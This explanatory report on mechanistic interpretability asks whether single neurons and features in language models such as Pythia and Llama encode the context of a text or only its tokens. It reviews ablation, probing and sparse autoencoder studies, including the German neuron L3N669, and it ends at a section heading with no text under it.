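# Do the components of a language model encode context, or only tokens?

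## What is the difference between encoding a token and encoding its context?

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and predicts how it continues. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how such networks arrive at their predictions, divide a network into small pieces and try to identify what each piece responds to. Some pieces respond to a single word. Others seem to respond to the kind of text the word appears in, such as French, computer code or step-by-step reasoning. But a piece that responds only to a few French words will also be active in French text and inactive elsewhere, so it is easy to mistake for one that responds to the language itself.

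### The parts of a model

The input to a model is a sequence of tokens, which are entries from a fixed list of words and word fragments. Most common words are one token. Other words are split into several, and the split can depend on whether a space comes before the word. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) note in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that "Harvard" is a single token after a space but becomes "Har" and "vard" without one. The list Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) made for their model in *GPT-NeoX-20B* has 50,257 entries, including separate tokens for runs of up to 24 spaces, which are common in code. At every position in the text, the model outputs the probability that each entry on the list comes next.

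For each position the model also keeps a vector, a row of several hundred to several thousand numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector the model stores for each token in its vocabulary. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result to it, so at any depth the stream is the embedding plus everything earlier layers have added. Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. The identity of the current token can therefore remain readable far into the model, which will complicate much of the evidence.

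A layer has two parts. Its attention part consists of several heads. At position t, a head assigns a weight to every position up to and including t, and the weights add up to 1. The head obtains them by comparing a vector computed at t (the query) with a vector computed at each of these positions, t itself included (the key). It then adds to the stream at t a weighted sum of what stands at those positions:

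output at t = Σ A(t, i) · W · h(i), summed over positions i up to t

Here h(i) is the stream at position i, A(t, i) is the weight and W is a matrix that the head learned in training. Every other operation in a standard transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, works on one position at a time, so only attention can carry information from an earlier token to the current position. *Sightline* (2026), a paper on tracing data through applications built on language models, bases its theory on this fact but makes an exception for hybrid models, which replace some attention layers with state-space layers that also carry information along the text. Elhage and colleagues observe that without any way to move information between positions, a model could predict the next token only from the current one. It could learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but nothing that depends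 on more than such pairs.

The other part of a layer is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which is made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies the stream at its position by a set of weights w, adds a constant b and passes the total through a nonlinear function σ that holds negative totals near zero:

a = σ(w · h + b)

The number a is the neuron's activation, and the neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to a. Much of the work on single neurons uses Pythia (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), a family of models released for research, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The smallest model has about 12,000 neurons, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model has about 524,000.

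Neurons often respond to several things that have no evident connection, so researchers also look for better units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite an activation vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …, with almost every z equal to zero

The standard SAE is trained to minimise the reconstruction error plus a multiple of the sum of the z values, and this added penalty pushes most of them to zero. A direction d together with its activation z is a feature. Nobody specifies the features in advance, so a person or another model names each one after training by looking at the texts on which it is most active. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of the word "bank" in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. A feature that covers both senses of the word in a small SAE may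 split, in a larger one, into one feature for "investment bank" and one for "river bank", or into low-level detectors that are active on the token "bank" wherever it appears.

A probe works the other way round, starting from a property the researcher has chosen. The researcher labels a set of texts, say as French or not French, records the model's activations on them and trains a simple classifier to predict the label. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information that predicts the label. But Barez and colleagues stress that the probe may have detected something that only correlates with the property, and that the model may not use the information. The choice of labelled texts matters as much as the classifier. Gurnee and colleagues probed for the language of a text by averaging the activations over whole sequences, and they warn that such a probe cannot distinguish a neuron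 for French nouns from one for French verbs. They then recorded the activation at every token.

### Removing a component

Probes and records of activation show correlations. To test whether the model depends on a component, researchers ablate it. They replace its activation with another value, run the model again and measure how much worse it predicts, which depends on the value they chose.

Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. This is simple, but zero is not a neutral value inside a network, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes about its own experiments. Suppose a head adds the value 100 to the residual stream at every position, whatever the text. Later layers have adapted to that 100, so removing it may greatly harm the model's performance, even though the head carries no information about the input. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024)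 credits this argument to the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda and uses mean ablation instead.

Mean ablation replaces a component's value with its average over a set of reference texts. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compute this average from 20,000 samples, separately for each position in the text. The head that always adds 100 has an average of 100, so mean ablation doesn't change its output. Resample ablation replaces the component's value with the value it takes on one other text. Both methods delete the information that varies across the reference texts and preserve whatever is constant across them, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*.

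When we test whether a neuron encodes context, the result can depend on the choice of reference texts. Suppose a neuron has activation 5 throughout French text and 0 throughout English text, and we test it on a French passage. Zero ablation replaces the 5 with 0. Mean ablation over French texts replaces it with 5, so the experimenter concludes that the neuron does nothing. If the reference texts are an even mix of French and English, the replacement is 2.5. Resampling replaces the activation with 0 if the other text is English and 5 if it is French. All of these results are correct, but for different questions.

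Mean ablation is also not always better in practice. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, treats a head's output as a reference average plus a variation around it. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. In pilot tests, the feasible variants of mean ablation barely distinguished one group of heads from another, so the study used zero ablation and took a large loss only as evidence that the model needs the heads in some way.

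### Which function of the tokens?

A model's input consists only of tokens and their order, so every activation is a function of them. The claim that a neuron encodes context "and not tokens" therefore cannot mean that its activation is independent of tokens, and showing only that the activation traces back to words does not refute the claim.

Models as wholes also clearly use context. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, compare a model's prediction error at the 500th token of a text with its error at the 50th. The error is lower at the 500th because the model has more preceding text to use. The dispute is about which function of the tokens each single component computes. Four levels cover most cases, and a component that somebody has labelled "river bank" can illustrate them.

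- Current token. The activation depends only on the token at this position, and the component is active on every "bank", including the ones that lend money.
- Short n-gram. An n-gram is a sequence of n adjacent tokens. The component is active on "bank" when "river" stands directly before it.
- Weighted count of surrounding words. Each nearby word adds or subtracts a fixed amount, in whatever order the words come. "Boat", "fish" and "water" add a point each, "loan" and "money" subtract one, and the component is active on "bank" when the total is high enough.
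- Property that survives rewording. The component is active where "bank" means the edge of a river, however the passage expresses this, and inactive where it means anything else.

These components would respond alike to most sentences about rivers, so a list of the texts that activate a component most strongly does little to show which kind it is. Chosen sentences can distinguish them. The n-gram component fails to respond to "He slept on the bank until the tide turned" because the word "river" is missing. The word-count component wrongly responds to "The bank gave the fish farm money for a boat and a water tank" because "fish", "boat" and "water" outnumber "money", even though the bank is a financial one.

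Trained language models do encode context at the n-gram level. Gurnee and colleagues probed Pythia models for 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose parts mean something else when they stand alone. They looked for neurons that respond to the second word when it follows the first, but not to either word in other contexts. They found many that separated these cases almost perfectly in the probing data. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated n-grams. A single neuron was therefore ambiguous, but the summed activations of three neurons from the same layer distinguished "social security" from nearly everything else.

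One of these neurons, in the second layer of the smallest model, also shows how a component can be mislabeled. When Gurnee and colleagues ran it over 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the fragment "he" inside German words that begin with "Schönhe". Anyone who saw only those 20 examples could reasonably have labeled the neuron "German".

The distinction between a word count and a property of the text is much less sharp than the distinction between a token and an n-gram. With enough words and well-chosen weights, a count will match many properties on nearly all ordinary text, and it is debatable whether a property like "is French" is much more than such a count.

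### Context-sensitive is not yet abstract

In this report, a component is context-sensitive if its activation on the same token changes when the preceding text changes. It is abstract if its activation stays the same when the wording changes but the property it is supposed to represent does not. It is token-driven if a few particular tokens are enough to activate it, whatever the surrounding text.

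Researchers often show that a component is context-sensitive and then describe it as if they had shown that it is abstract. The n-gram detector for "river bank" is context-sensitive because it treats "bank" differently after "river" and after "savings", but it is not abstract because it misses river banks described in other words. Real components can also be context-sensitive without being abstract. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that is active on the word "return" in programs written in Go but not in other programming languages, many of which use the same word. Since the token is the same in each case, the neuron must be responding to more than the current token. However, the result is also consistent with the neuron depending on one or two keywords that only Go programs contain.

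A component can be both context-sensitive and token-driven. Suppose a neuron is active on each of the twenty tokens after any occurrence of "river". Its activation on "bank" depends on the preceding text, yet inserting the single word "river" into a cookery book is enough to activate it. Induction heads are another example. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it, so after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" they raise the probability of "sat". Olsson and colleagues emphasise that the rule works for any pair of tokens, even in random sequences. In this basic form, an induction head is highly sensitive to context, but it takes a literal token from that context. If the first sentence had said that the cat "lay" on the mat, the head would raise the probability of "lay" instead.

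To establish that a component is abstract takes two comparisons, one in which the wording changes and the property stays, and one in which the property changes. The second is easy to forget. A component with the same activation on every text passes any test of rewording perfectly. Barez and colleagues propose a score for consistency under paraphrase that has this weakness if used alone. They take several paraphrases of an input, measure the effect s of ablating the component on each, compute

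1 − Var(s) / E[s²]

and average the result over inputs. If the effect is 2 on both of two paraphrases, the score is 1. If it is 2 on one and 0 on the other, the mean is 1, the variance is 1 and the mean square is 2, so the score is 1/2. But the head that adds 100 to everything could do the same damage under zero ablation on every paraphrase, and it too would score 1. A high score supports a claim about context only together with evidence that the effect shrinks or disappears when the property is absent.

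### How much of an activation does the current token explain?

The lowest of the four levels allows a simple calculation. Record a component's activation a at every position in a collection of texts. For each token on the list, average a over all the places where that token occurs. Then compare the variance of these averages with the variance of a as a whole:

Var(E[a | current token]) / Var(a)

The ratio is 1 if the current token determines the activation, and 0 if knowing the token does not change the expected activation.

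French and English share the words "table" and "image". Suppose that each of the four combinations of word and language accounts for a quarter of the positions. The three neurons below have activation 1 where they are active and 0 elsewhere.

| Neuron is active on | Average on "table" | Average on "image" | Variance of the averages | Variance of the activation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table" in both languages | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
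| both words in French | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| "table" in French only | 1/2 | 0 | 1/16 | 3/16 | 1/3 |

In the last row, the neuron is active at a quarter of the positions, so its variance is 1/4 × 3/4, or 3/16. Its averages of 1/2 and 0 each differ from the overall mean by 1/4, so their variance is 1/16.

This example illustrates the distinction but would make a poor test on ordinary text, because its neat values depend on words and languages occurring independently of each other. If 90% of the occurrences of "table" are in French and 90% of those of "image" are in English, the neuron that is active throughout French averages 0.9 on "table" and 0.1 on "image". The variance of the averages rises to 0.16 and the ratio rises from 0 to 0.64, even though the neuron has not changed. In real text the imbalance is usually far worse, since a word like "le" is very common in French and rare in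 English. To separate token from context, an experimenter has to deliberately put the same tokens in different contexts.

A low ratio also doesn't distinguish among the three higher levels. For example, a neuron that is active whenever the preceding token is "cette" would score 0 if "cette" came before "table" and "image" equally often, even though the neuron detects only one French word.

### A layer that can only depend on the current token

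In one case the design of the model settles the matter without any experiment. In the usual transformer layer, the two parts run one after the other. Attention adds its result to the stream, and the MLP then works on the sum:

h′ = h + Attention(h), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Even in the first layer, then, the neurons receive whatever attention has just brought in from earlier positions. The Pythia models use a different arrangement, as does GPT-NeoX-20B. Both parts take the same input and the layer adds up the results. Leaving aside the rescaling of the input that precedes each part, this amounts to

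h″ = h + Attention(h) + MLP(h)

Black and colleagues chose this design for efficiency, citing a 15% gain in training throughput in an earlier code base. As a side effect, the input h in the first layer is still the bare embedding of the current token, because no attention has yet added anything to it. The embedding doesn't contain the token's position either, because these models use rotary embeddings, which introduce position through a rotation inside the attention computation. *Curved Inference* (2025) notes that in such models the stream starts as the token's embedding alone.

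Every first-layer neuron in a Pythia model therefore depends only on the current token, which is why Gurnee and colleagues leave this layer out of their search for n-grams. A table with one activation for each token on the list would describe such a neuron completely. Its ratio on the measure above is 1 on any collection of texts, unless its activation never varies. The neuron may well be active mostly in French, since embeddings can reflect that "le" and "avec" are French words, and a neuron can respond to hundreds of such tokens. But its activation on "avec" is the same in an English sentence as in a French one.

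The attention heads in the first layer do receive earlier tokens, but only their embeddings. Each head adds a sum of separate contributions to the stream, one for each token, with weights that depend on the tokens and the distances between them. This sum is already close to a weighted word count. The neurons first receive the sum in the second layer, and from that layer on, the design no longer rules out any of the four levels.

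## Do single neurons respond to the kind of text they are in?

Beyond the first layer, only experiments can show how much of the preceding text a neuron depends on. One of the first detailed experiments examined grammar in an older type of network.

### Grammatical number in an older network

The LSTM (long short-term memory network) was a common design for language models before the transformer. It reads a text one word at a time and has no attention mechanism for looking back at earlier words, so its units must store any information the model will need later. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied how a model with 1,300 such units chooses between "greets" and "greet" after a phrase like "the boy near the cars".

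The test is informative when the second noun differs in number from the first. A unit that follows the most recent noun favours the correct verb, "greets", after "the boy near the car", but the incorrect "greet" after "the boy near the cars". If the model still favours "greets" after "cars", something in it must have retained the information that "boy" is singular.

Lakretz and colleagues generated 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural, and counted how often the model gave the correct verb form the higher probability. They then repeated the test with each unit fixed at zero, one at a time. Accuracy fell most when they did this to unit 776 or unit 988.

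| Example of the sentence type | Accuracy of the intact model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the boy near the car" | 99.2% | little change | little change |
| "the boy near the cars" | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |
| "the boys near the car" | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
| "the boys near the cars" | 99.0% | 78.3% | little change |

Without unit 988, the model loses track of singular subjects, and without unit 776, it loses track of plural ones. Removing any other unit did not consistently have this effect. Ten other units also indicate whether the subject is singular or plural, but only until the next noun, when they switch to that noun's number. When both nouns have the same number, these ten would be easy to confuse with units 776 and 988.

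Lakretz and colleagues also worked out how the two units protect what they store. An LSTM unit updates its memory C at each word t by

C(t) = f · C(t−1) + i · C̃(t)

Here C̃ is the new content, and f and i are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much old content the unit keeps and how much new content it adds. Another unit, 1150, stays active from the subject to its verb, even when a different verb comes between them, and drops off right afterwards. While it is active, its connections push f towards 1 and i towards 0 in both number units, so the plural "cars" cannot overwrite the singular "boy".

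The two number units are context-sensitive, since their activation at "cars" depends on a noun three words back. They also generalise across wording to some extent, because the sentences used 20 different nouns. However, the subject is always the first noun in these sentences, so a unit that stored the first noun's number would behave the same way. Grammatical number is also a property of one earlier word, whereas "is French" describes a whole text.

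### Finding one neuron among thousands

Gurnee and colleagues searched seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for neurons that respond to whole texts of one kind. They used k-sparse probes, which can give a non-zero weight to at most k neurons, because an ordinary probe uses all the neurons in a layer and its accuracy doesn't show which of them matter. With k = 1, the probe uses only the neuron that best predicts the label.

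The search becomes difficult for larger k, because a layer of 2,048 neurons contains about 3 × 10¹⁴ sets of five. Gurnee and colleagues first discarded the neurons whose average activation hardly differs between the two classes. They then trained a probe on the rest, kept the neurons with the largest weights, and repeated this until only k remained. For small k they could also compute the best set exactly.

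They scored each probe by combining its precision P (the share of texts it labels French that really are French) with its recall R (the share of French texts it finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Looking at precision and recall separately can help show what a neuron responds to. A neuron with high precision and low recall for French may respond to something narrower, such as French nouns. One with low precision and high recall may respond to something broader, or to several unrelated things.

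To look for context neurons, they labelled parliamentary speeches by language, source files by programming language, and other texts by the part of Pythia's training data they came from. They picked candidates by each neuron's average activation over a text, then checked the activations token by token, because a neuron with activation 4 on a quarter of the tokens and 0 on the rest has the same average as one with activation 1 on every token.

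Many of the neurons passed this check. Gurnee and colleagues describe one neuron that is active on tokens in French text, one on tokens in Go code and one on tokens in US patent office documents, each with little activity elsewhere, and they show 21 more examples. They also compared neurons' activations on the same token in different contexts. The neuron that responds to "return" only in Go is an example from this comparison, and it is in a middle layer of the 1-billion-parameter model. They suggest that one function of such neurons is to help the model distinguish different uses of the same token.

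These results rule out the lowest of the four levels, where a neuron's activity depends only on the current token. A single n-gram is also unlikely to explain why a neuron is active on most tokens of a text, because the neighbouring words keep changing. But a neuron could still produce this pattern by adding up evidence from many typical French words.

### Why the damage shrinks in larger models

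Gurnee and colleagues then set context neurons to zero on every token and measured the model's prediction error, or loss. The loss rose on the kind of text the neurons respond to and hardly changed on other text. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing a single neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the increase was only 0.2%.

The effect is 40 times smaller in a model with about 43 times as many neurons. It looks as if the effect is simply diluted across more neurons, but with only two data points the match may be a coincidence, and at least three different changes inside the model could produce it.

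The larger model may have several neurons with the same function. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found a clear case in Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. Six neurons in six different layers raise the probability of words that begin with a vowel after "an". The researchers measured the effect of ablating neurons by the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after, which is 0 if the predictions don't change. On prompts ending in "an", ablating all six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while ablating six random neurons had almost no effect.

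They also tried every subset of the six on 100 prompts, with nearly all other neurons in those layers switched off. The mean divergence was 0.06 with all six neurons in place and 4.56 with none. Removing any one of them left it between 0.06 and 0.07, so anyone testing them one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. But in another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing one particular neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

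The larger model may also have split the work of one neuron among several more specialized ones. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of words in capital letters, for which a small model may have a single neuron while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting in online posts. If the French neuron had been split this way, removing one of the resulting neurons would make the model perform much worse on a few French texts and no worse on the rest, so the average effect would be small.

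Or the larger model may get the same information elsewhere, for instance from the current token, which often reveals the language by itself. A neuron could then track French perfectly and still contribute little, so a loss of 0.2% doesn't show that the larger model's neuron responds to French less reliably than the smaller model's.

### French names and code comments

Two kinds of exception are harder to fit with the labels. Gurnee and colleagues report that the French neuron is also active outside French text, on French names and other tokens strongly linked to France. Many of the code neurons are inactive in comments, the notes programmers write inside their code for human readers.

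If a French name in an English sentence is enough to activate the French neuron, the neuron is responding to the token at least in those cases. Its activation on the English words that follow would help show whether it responds only to the name and stops at once, or stays active as if the passage were French.

A neuron for "this file is Go code" should remain active in comments, since they are part of the program. This neuron is inactive there, which suggests that it responds to something more local, such as whether the words at this point are code. That could be a sensible use of context, since the model should predict ordinary English inside a comment, but a neuron that only detects code tokens would also be inactive there.

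Gurnee and colleagues take the exceptions as support for the main role of these neurons, but they warn that the model's categories may not match ours. To prove that a neuron represents only French, a researcher would have to decide what counts as French and then search billions of tokens for rare counterexamples. Even a neuron with many counterexamples can score well. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet titles made up fewer than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which are rare among randomly chosen tokens and so barely affected the score.

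### Why the strongest examples mislead

The quickest way to label a neuron is to read the texts that activate it most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how this method can go wrong. BERT, a model Google released in 2018, represents a sentence as a vector of 768 numbers. The researchers ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through BERT and looked at the ten sentences with the highest values for a given number in the vector.

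Neuron 221 seemed easy to interpret within each kind of text, but the three patterns had nothing obvious in common. Among Quora questions, the sentences that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they were about historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two people read each list without telling them whether it contained top sentences or random ones. Both readers found a pattern in 80% of the lists for single numbers and in only 14% of the lists of random sentences, so the patterns were real. But they also found a pattern in 82% of the lists for random directions. These directions are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 numbers, and there is no reason to expect such a mixture to represent one concept. Across the four collections,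 a single number showed 2.5 different patterns on average.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ones furthest out in any direction tend to be neighbours and share a topic. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so its outermost sentences in that direction share a different topic. A few odd sentences also appear repeatedly. In the Quora collection, the 1% of sentences furthest from the others filled 48% of the top places, although the illusion persisted after the researchers removed them.

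The result for BERT's sentence vector doesn't apply directly to MLP neurons. Gurnee and colleagues point out that each MLP neuron has its own nonlinearity, which can lead training to align a concept with a single neuron. Nothing similar ties a concept to a single number in a sentence vector. Still, MLP neurons can also be misleading, like the one that seemed to detect German because of words beginning with "Schönhe".

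Gurnee and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in neurons that seemed to recognise athletes in particular sports. When they averaged each neuron's activation for every token in the vocabulary, most of these neurons responded to anything about the sport, and the hockey neuron apparently responded to Canada. Average activations for every token, taken from several collections of text, are a much safer basis for labelling a neuron than the twenty examples that activate it most.

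### Neurons for programming languages

Programming languages are a harder test than human languages because they share so many keywords. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, looked for neurons specific to 11 of them and to English. For each neuron, they computed the share of tokens in each language on which it is active, and rescaled these shares to add up to 1. They then took the entropy

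−Σ p(z) log p(z), summed over the languages z

A neuron active in only one language has an entropy of 0, and one equally active in all twelve has an entropy of log 12, about 2.5. The researchers selected about 400 low-entropy neurons per language and set their activations to zero.

In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the neurons targeted for one programming language mostly raised the prediction error in that language, but for C# and Java the gap between the target and the other languages was much smaller. In CodeLlama 7B, a related model with extra training on code, the removals had little effect on any programming language, and removing more than 12,500 neurons sometimes hurt other languages more than the target.

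Kargaran and colleagues note that Llama's representations of C# and Java programs are the closest to those of equivalent programs in other languages, and that C# has one of the largest sets of keywords. Neurons that respond to keywords would be hard to separate by language when the languages share many keywords. Neurons that respond to a broader context, such as C-style code, would also be hard to separate, so the failure to separate them is compatible with both views.

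Yin, Gu and Shen (2026), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, had more success by changing how they selected the neurons. When they repeated the entropy method on the same Llama model, ablating its "Java neurons" slightly improved the model's Java. They replaced it with a score that also takes account of a neuron's influence on the loss L:

average of |a| · |∂L/∂a| over programs in one language

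The researchers assigned a neuron to a language only if its score for that language was at least 1.5 times its score for any other. After ablating each language's neurons, they had the model write programs and counted the problems it solved within three attempts. As a control, they ablated the same number of random neurons.

| Language of the ablated set | Neurons | Problems solved in that language: before | After | After random ablation | Worst-affected other language |
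|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 315 | 34.8% | 4.3% | 32.9% | C++: 47.6% to 38.4% |
| Java | 1,008 | 49.4% | 27.4% | 51.2% | C++: 47.6% to 43.3% |
| C++ | 2,290 | 47.6% | 6.7% | 31.1% | Java: 49.4% to 31.7% |
| Python | 4,656 | 46.3% | 7.9% | 37.8% | JavaScript: 40.9% to 9.2% |

The result for Go is striking because 315 neurons are only 0.02% of the total. The controls make some of the other results less striking. Removing 2,290 random neurons lowered the model's C++ score by a third, and the Python neurons were almost as important for JavaScript as for Python. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a larger model that specialises in code, removing the Python neurons barely affected JavaScript. The scores are also noisy, since removing 315 random neurons from Llama raised its Java score by four points.

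Yin and colleagues chose these neurons for their influence on the loss in one language, so large damage in that language is partly due to how they were selected. The small effect of the Go set on the other languages is more informative, but it doesn't show what activates the neurons. A neuron that responds to the Go keyword "func" and helps to predict the next few tokens could produce the same results.

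Other groups of neurons show similar selectivity. In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025), zeroing neurons specific to a human language or a culture raised the prediction error mainly for that language or culture, while zeroing random neurons had a negligible effect. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the 0.1% of neurons most important for language tasks in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct lowered accuracy by 19.6 percentage points on those tasks and by 0.4 points on other kinds of tasks. The pattern was the same whether the neurons' activations were replaced with zero, their mean or activations from another input. But both results are for groups of neurons, and a group can be specific to a language even if each neuron in it responds to only a few words.

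### Circuits made of neurons

*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) identified 5,228 grammar neurons in a model with about 459,000 neurons. Disabling them changed the part of speech of the predicted word in 41.2% of cases, compared with 3.6% for random neurons.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied the agreement of subject and verb in Llama 3.1 8B, again with nouns in between. They looked for a circuit, a small part of the model that can do the task alone, and replaced the activations of all other MLP neurons with averages. With m as the model's preference for the correct verb form over the wrong one, they computed

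faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where "nothing" means that every neuron has its average value. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model. They then removed the circuit and kept everything else, which should bring the same ratio close to 0. About 200 neurons came close to the ideal on both measures, if we count a neuron separately at each position in the text. Researchers had usually built such circuits from SAE features because they thought single neurons responded to too many things. In this test, neurons did equally well with circuits of similar size.

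In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a version of this model with further training to follow instructions, a single neuron in layer 23 has a large effect on answers about state capitals. Arora and colleagues asked the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" By scaling the neuron's activation up or down, they could make the model name the state instead of the capital for most of the questions. An automatically generated description of the neuron reads roughly "the word 'is' in text about state capitals". If the description is right, the neuron distinguishes one use of a very common word from all others. Other neurons in the circuit for this type of question seem much closer to token level, including one described as "words ending in 'un'".

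In all these studies, the researchers first chose a property or task. Shilov and colleagues instead searched 10 million prompts for groups of neurons that repeatedly influence a prediction together. A group passed their test on a new prompt if the prediction changed when they removed the group and stayed the same when they kept the group but ablated nearly all other neurons in the same layers. Groups of up to 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of prompts, compared with 3% for shuffled groups.

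When a language model sorted these groups by function, 42.3% were for common phrases such as "make up" and another 19.5% lowered the probability of a particular word. Only 9.0% related to a topic, such as football or abstract algebra. Context neurons could still be common, because the categories describe how a group affects the next word, not what activates it. The test also required a large change in a single prediction, so a neuron that is active throughout French text and improves each prediction by a fraction of a percent would not pass.

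## Does the damage from an ablation show that a neuron carries context?

If a model predicts German much worse without a certain neuron, that suggests the neuron represents German. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) examines one such neuron closely enough to test that conclusion.

### The German neuron in Pythia 70M

The neuron is number 669 in layer 3 (L3N669) of the Pythia model with 70 million parameters. Quirke and colleagues recorded 10,000 of its activations on German text and 10,000 on English text, all from proceedings of the European Parliament. They fitted a probe to tell the two languages apart from this neuron's activation alone, using 16,000 of the examples to find the best threshold. On the remaining 4,000, the probe reached an F1 of 0.97. Both languages come from the same kind of speeches, so a difference in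 topic is unlikely to explain this result, but a difference in words still could.

They then ran the model on German text with the neuron fixed at its average activation on English text. The loss rose by over 10%, a large effect for one neuron out of about 12,000.

### Two routes from the neuron to the prediction

A neuron can affect the next-token prediction through the vector it adds to the residual stream. Its direct effect comes from that vector reaching the output without passing through later layers. The rest is its indirect effect, which arises because later layers also take the vector as input, and this changes what they add to the stream.

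To measure the direct effect, Quirke and colleagues ran the intact model and saved the activations of all later layers. They then ran it again with the neuron fixed at its English average, but inserted the saved activations into the later layers. Those layers' outputs are therefore the same as in the intact run, so any extra loss comes from the neuron's direct path to the output. For the indirect effect they did the reverse, inserting the later layers' activations from a run with the neuron ablated into a run with it intact. The two losses need not add up to the total, because loss is not a linear function of the layers' outputs.

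Both effects turned out to be large on German text. The model's weights alone show which tokens the direct effect favours. Leaving aside a final rescaling, the neuron changes the score of a token v by

a · (w · u(v))

where a is the activation, w is the vector that the neuron adds to the stream per unit of activation, and u(v) is the vector the output layer uses to score v. Quirke and colleagues computed w · u(v) for 188 frequent German tokens and 188 frequent English ones, after removing tokens that are frequent in both languages. The neuron strongly raises the German tokens and has almost no effect on the English ones.

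This is a word-frequency boost. A higher activation strengthens the boost but can't shift it from one German word to another, so common German words become more likely whether or not they fit the sentence. The boost would be useful to a model whose only information was that the next word is probably German. We can therefore learn little from the boost about how the neuron detects German, or how far back in the text the evidence lies.

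The indirect effect is more specific. Some neurons in later layers detect the start of a common German trigram (three tokens in a row) and make the token that completes it more likely, but only if L3N669 is active. Quirke and colleagues call this combination a contextual n-gram. As an invented example of how it could work, suppose a later neuron receives +1 from the first two tokens of a trigram and +1 from L3N669, and has a constant of −1.5. The total is 0.5 with both inputs, so the neuron is active, but −0.5 with only one, so it stays near zero.

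Here the same two tokens lead to different predictions depending on L3N669, so the later layers use its activation as a condition. This is better evidence about context than the frequency boost is. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the condition reduces interference, because a small model has to detect far more n-grams than it has neurons, and a neuron for a German n-gram could otherwise activate on unrelated text.

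However, the researchers selected trigrams on which the ablation had a large effect. They searched German text for places where the ablation did a lot of damage through its indirect effect, then kept trigrams that the intact model predicted well and for which the indirect effect exceeded the direct one. Ablating the neuron more than doubles the loss on the resulting 189 trigrams. The researchers say that they picked cases where the neuron matters and make no claim about n-grams in general. The selection also partly explains why the indirect effect dominates in this set.

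To test each trigram in isolation, they placed it after 20 tokens drawn at random from the 100 most frequent German tokens, so the prompt had no grammar or topic. If the trigrams still depend on L3N669 in these prompts, a random series of common German tokens is apparently enough to activate it.

### Detecting German without affecting the prediction

Quirke and colleagues also searched checkpoints saved during training for other German neurons. They found 229 that distinguished German from English with an F1 of at least 0.85 at some point in training. When they ablated these neurons one at a time, most of the ablations had no noticeable effect on the loss in either language.

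Most of the 229 neurons detected German well only briefly, around checkpoint 10, so ablating them only in the finished model would not be a fair test. The researchers repeated the ablations at every tenth checkpoint, and the damage was small throughout. A probe can therefore identify the language of a text from a neuron that the model hardly uses. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) also distinguishes what a probe can extract from what changes the model's behaviour, in its case when a model learns from examples in a prompt.

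The history of L3N669 separates ablation damage from the ability to distinguish languages even more clearly. The neuron's F1 for distinguishing the languages had reached 0.9 by checkpoint 13. Ablating it raised the loss on German text by only 0.4% at checkpoint 20, but by over 10% at checkpoint 100. Its ability to distinguish the languages improved only a little in that time, so most of the added damage must come from changes in the layers that read the neuron.

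The model had also learned the selected trigrams by around checkpoint 10, long before its predictions of them depended on L3N669, and it predicted them only marginally better afterwards. Ablating the neuron doubles the loss on these trigrams, but this therefore doesn't mean that the neuron had halved it. It remains unclear why the model came to rely on the neuron for trigrams it could already predict well.

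### How much damage does the replacement value do?

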